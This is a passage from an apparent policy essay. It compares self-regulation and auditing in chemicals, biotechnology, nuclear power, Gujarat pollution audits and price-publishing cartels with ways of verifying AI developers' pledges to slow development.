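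King and Lenox tested the programme using the toxic emissions figures that American plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Their data cover 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. The programme's members included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

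Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the programme began, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. In a stricter test, based on companies that joined or left during the period, King and Lenox found no significant effect either way. They therefore had some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members, but no evidence that the programme helped.

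They suggest that membership shielded careless companies from pressure to improve, because those companies looked like careful ones. Campaigners may also have turned their attention to companies outside the programme. A promise to slow AI development that nobody checks could benefit a dishonest developer in the same way, because the public would group that developer with those that had slowed down.

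The companies that joined may also have differed from the rest in ways that affected their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using information about a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. In an earlier version of the paper, they give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure makes Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure does not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If plants like the one in Louisiana then become cleaner or dirtier, the programme is a likely cause.

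The published study covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Emissions at all plants were falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership offset nearly four years of reductions. The method assumes that a company does not transfer cleaner technology between its plants, which is doubtful for a company like Dow.

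The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 percent. When they matched members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, the estimate was only 0.66. Both methods found an improvement, but its size is uncertain.

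The difference may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and gets into the news, while slightly higher emissions usually do neither. AI developers might likewise be better at keeping agents from damaging their own systems than at limiting their research.

### Adding a certificate

The trade association announced in 2002 that it would require independent audits, and members had to complete the first round between 2005 and 2007. According to an early draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company has to renew its certificate every three years. The certificate confirms that the company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but it does not require any particular level of emissions.

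The audits had no detectable effect on pollution. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible difference, on average, between how emissions changed after 2005 at members' plants and how they changed elsewhere. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities.

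These averages could hide improvements at some plants. The programme also had less to add by then, because laws and regulations covered 75 percent of its original activities in 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988. Still, the lack of change in emissions is not very surprising, since the auditors were looking at management systems. The American Chemistry Council's *Measuring our progress to enhance our performance* says that members began reporting more performance figures in 2024, which may give outsiders more to judge them by.

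The White House Accord of September 2026 could have a similar weakness, because its outside auditors would assess a company's controls and not its pace of development.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1973 the biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer worked out how to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some of their colleagues worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in the journal *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

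- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where those bacteria did not already have it;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

These terms were narrow and fairly precise, so a biologist could usually tell whether they covered a planned experiment. Nobody inspected laboratories. Berg later recalled that scientists universally observed the moratorium, and no clear breach seems to have become public. This is weaker evidence than an audit would provide, since a secret breach might have left no trace, but scientists had little to gain from results they couldn't publish.

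Cohen also controlled a plasmid that other laboratories wanted, a small ring of DNA that carries new genes into bacteria. He sent it only to researchers who agreed not to pass it on or use it for certain hazardous experiments. An AI chipmaker could attach similar conditions to its sales, though it would have much more money to lose by refusing a customer.

The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger, but that the riskiest experiments should still wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants.

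The best-known breaches are of these later rules. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing with a Harvard group to copy the gene for rat insulin, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. By their account, they destroyed the material when they realised this and repeated the work with a permitted plasmid. The public learned of the episode only when *Science* reported it that September. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department.

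The guidelines covered institutions that received federal money but not private companies, and bills to extend them to everyone failed in Congress. Large drug companies said they would comply voluntarily, though they objected to disclosing commercial plans and to a limit of 10 litres on bacterial cultures. Eli Lilly asked the NIH for permission to exceed that limit, though no law required it to ask. In 1980 the NIH set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing companies' plans in confidence, but it had no power to inspect companies that did not take part. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further in 1977 and made the guidelines compulsory for everyone working there.

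A company could also gain an advantage without breaking any rule. The guidelines restricted synthetic DNA far less than DNA copied from human cells. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, and its academic partners built a gene for human insulin from laboratory chemicals. The Harvard group had chosen human DNA, so in 1978 it took its experiment to a high-security military laboratory at Porton Down in England, where the work failed because of contamination. That September, Genentech announced that it had made human insulin. Similarly, California's SB 27 covers only AI models above a certain size, so a developer could gain an advantage with smaller models without breaking the law.

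### Nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every operator of a commercial reactor in the United States joined. They had good reason to care about each other's safety, because another serious accident could have turned the country against nuclear power, and federal law already made operators share the cost of compensating victims.

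Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other operators spends about two weeks at each plant, watching people work and asking questions. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It gives the report to the operator but does not publish it.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does not show its plant grades to the public, but an operator with a bad grade still loses money and the respect of its peers. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives every plant's grade, with the company's name beside it. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

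The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant, backs up INPO. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice disclosed its assessment to the NRC, and one of those disclosures led to a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists features that successful programmes tend to share, including an outside threat from regulators or campaigners and an impartial check on compliance. INPO had both to some degree, while Responsible Care began without an impartial check.

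Campaigners tried to obtain analyses of safety incidents that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep them confidential, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them to the public. INPO argued that plant staff would be less candid if their words might become public. An AI company could make the same argument about employees who talk to an evaluator.

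### Peach Bottom

INPO repeatedly criticised how the Philadelphia Electric Company managed its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but for several years it did not get the changes it wanted. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after receiving information that operators were sleeping in the control room. It found that staff had periodically slept or been inattentive on duty for at least five months. The NRC's own inspectors, who were stationed at the plant, had also missed this.

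INPO had more influence after the shutdown. It judged the company's recovery plan inadequate, and in early 1988 it delivered a scathing assessment that blamed senior management. The company's chief executive and president soon left. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million and allowed the reactors to restart in 1989.

People who lived near Peach Bottom could not have known before the shutdown how poorly INPO rated the plant. Publishing the ratings might have put pressure on Philadelphia Electric sooner, but its staff might also have told INPO less. The case also suggests that embedded evaluators can work on site and still not know what happens there at night.

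The average American nuclear reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. Every operator joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying the chemical industry instead.

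Later experience was mixed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage, which had taken years to develop.

### Who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to undergo independent audits since 1996. An auditor visits each factory three times a year, measures its pollution and reports to the state regulator. The regulator can disqualify a dishonest auditor, and an audit firm may not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

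Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. An honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in their sample, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 factories in two regions. They chose about half of the factories at random and changed the audit system there in four ways:

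- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Rechecking a fifth of the measurements is enough to make regular cheating risky. If an auditor invents ten readings, the chance that the engineers recheck at least one of them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent.

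Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors put 73 percent of factories just below the limit, with readings of at least three-quarters of it, but only 19 percent were in that range.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal. The new system cut that share by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. Under the old system, auditors reported about 85 percent of readings as legal but only 56 percent were, so about one in three reports of a legal reading was wrong. Under the new system about one in twelve was wrong, assuming that auditors' errors always favoured the factory.

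Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories with the new rules, so better incentives explain the result, not just better auditors. The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes work best together. A factory could still bribe its auditor if central payment were the only change, and an auditor known to be lenient would still attract customers if rechecks were the only change.

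The factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported accurately. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the factories in the sample. If it had never punished any factories, better audits might have made the reports more accurate without reducing pollution.

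Each year, about 30 percent of the factories assigned to the new system submitted no audit report, much the same as before. Auditors also still reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit. But Gujarat's regulator found the results convincing enough to require random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

AI companies currently choose their own evaluators. They could instead pay compulsory fees into a common fund, as banks do for their examiners, and let a separate body appoint the evaluators. A second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's checks, for example by rechecking a fifth of the computing jobs that the first team had accepted as safety research.

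### Publicity that helped firms collude

Good information about rivals helps hold any agreement together, including one that harms customers. Nearly all the cane sugar refiners in the United States formed the Sugar Institute at the end of 1927. Its code of ethics required each refiner to announce its prices and terms openly and stick to them for every customer. The refiners presented this as a campaign against unfair secret discounts.

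David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied detailed notes of the Sugar Institute's weekly meetings in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001). The Institute made the refiners' business practices uniform, but did not set prices or sales quotas. The uniform practices raised prices because a refiner could no longer easily hide a price cut by offering cheap storage or a generous payment to a broker.

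The refiners used their meetings to interpret the rules and to explain actions that a rival might have mistaken for cheating. Some of them did cheat, but the others usually retaliated in a limited way instead of starting an all-out price war. AI developers that wanted to slow down together would similarly need common definitions, regular reports, and a forum to settle doubtful cases before anyone resumed racing.

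The Supreme Court ruled against the Institute in 1936. The Court objected to the steps the refiners took to hold each other to their announced prices, not to the announcements themselves.

In Denmark, publishing concrete prices raised them without any known agreement among the firms. According to Albaek and colleagues, makers of ready-mixed concrete had been giving customers secret discounts, which the competition authority took as a sign of weak competition. In 1993 the authority decided to collect and publish the prices each firm actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions, hoping to increase competition.

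Average prices for those grades rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise, and concluded that publishing prices had reduced competition. Firms have little reason to make a published price cut because rivals can match it almost at once, whereas a secret cut may win customers for months.

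Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures could have a similar side effect, because they would include more than the share of compute a company uses for capabilities research. A developer that uses 11 percent of its compute to check for misuse might see that a rival uses only 4 percent, and reduce its own share. Figures on the compute used to serve customers might also show when rivals have no spare capacity, which would make it safer to raise prices. Journalists and customers could use the same figures to criticise the company that devotes the least compute to safety, so the overall effect of publication is uncertain. One cautious approach would be to publish the research share promptly, give the other figures to the auditor, and release them after a delay.

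### Where the comparisons with AI fail

| Case | Terms published | Checker | Sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Codes of practice without emission limits | Mainly the companies themselves | Expulsion, apparently never used | No sign of lower pollution; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Codes and certification rules | Outside auditors of management systems | Failing the audit | No detectable average effect |
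| DNA moratorium | Two kinds of experiment | Nobody | Loss of reputation | No clear breach known in seven months |
| INPO | General standards; grades kept confidential | INPO staff and other operators | Peer pressure, higher premiums, the regulator | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns, for several possible reasons |
| Gujarat, old audits | Legal pollution limits | Auditor chosen by the factory | Fines, closure, loss of utilities | 29% of readings falsely reported as legal |
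| Gujarat, new audits | The same limits | Randomly assigned auditor, with rechecks | The same, plus lower pay for inaccurate auditors | 80% fewer false reports; less pollution |
| Sugar Institute | Prices and contract terms | The Institute and its members | Limited retaliation | Higher prices |
| Danish concrete | Actual prices; no known agreement | Competition authority | Rivals could match price cuts | Prices up 15–20% |

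An AI developer that breaks a pledge to slow down might gain a lead that its rivals can never close, while a chemical company that breaks its pledge only saves some money. An unchecked promise could therefore be even less reliable in AI than it was in Responsible Care. King and Lenox could measure that programme's failure only because American law makes factories report their emissions. Without comparable records of AI research, a failed slowdown might go unnoticed.

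The biologists who joined the 1974 moratorium gave up a few experiments for seven months. They mostly worked at universities, had nothing to sell yet, and could catch up later. The commercial race to produce insulin is a closer parallel to AI, but it began after the moratorium ended.

INPO's members had even less reason to cheat. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing safety methods with each other. A well-run reactor also spends more time producing electricity, so following INPO's advice could pay for itself. An AI developer that slows down, by contrast, may lose customers and researchers to a rival that does not.

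Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of interchangeable audit firms, and two competent engineers measuring pollution from the same chimney should get similar results. There are about five frontier AI developers, and few organisations are qualified to evaluate them. Choosing an evaluator at random would not add much independence if they all have similar funders and friends. Two honest evaluators could also disagree about whether an experiment counts as capabilities research, so a recheck would not always show which of them was wrong.

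The sugar refiners and concrete makers earned more by not undercutting each other, and once they could see each other's prices, each had good reason to keep doing so. AI developers, by contrast, would lose revenue by slowing down, and in a close race, seeing each other's figures could tempt them to speed up.
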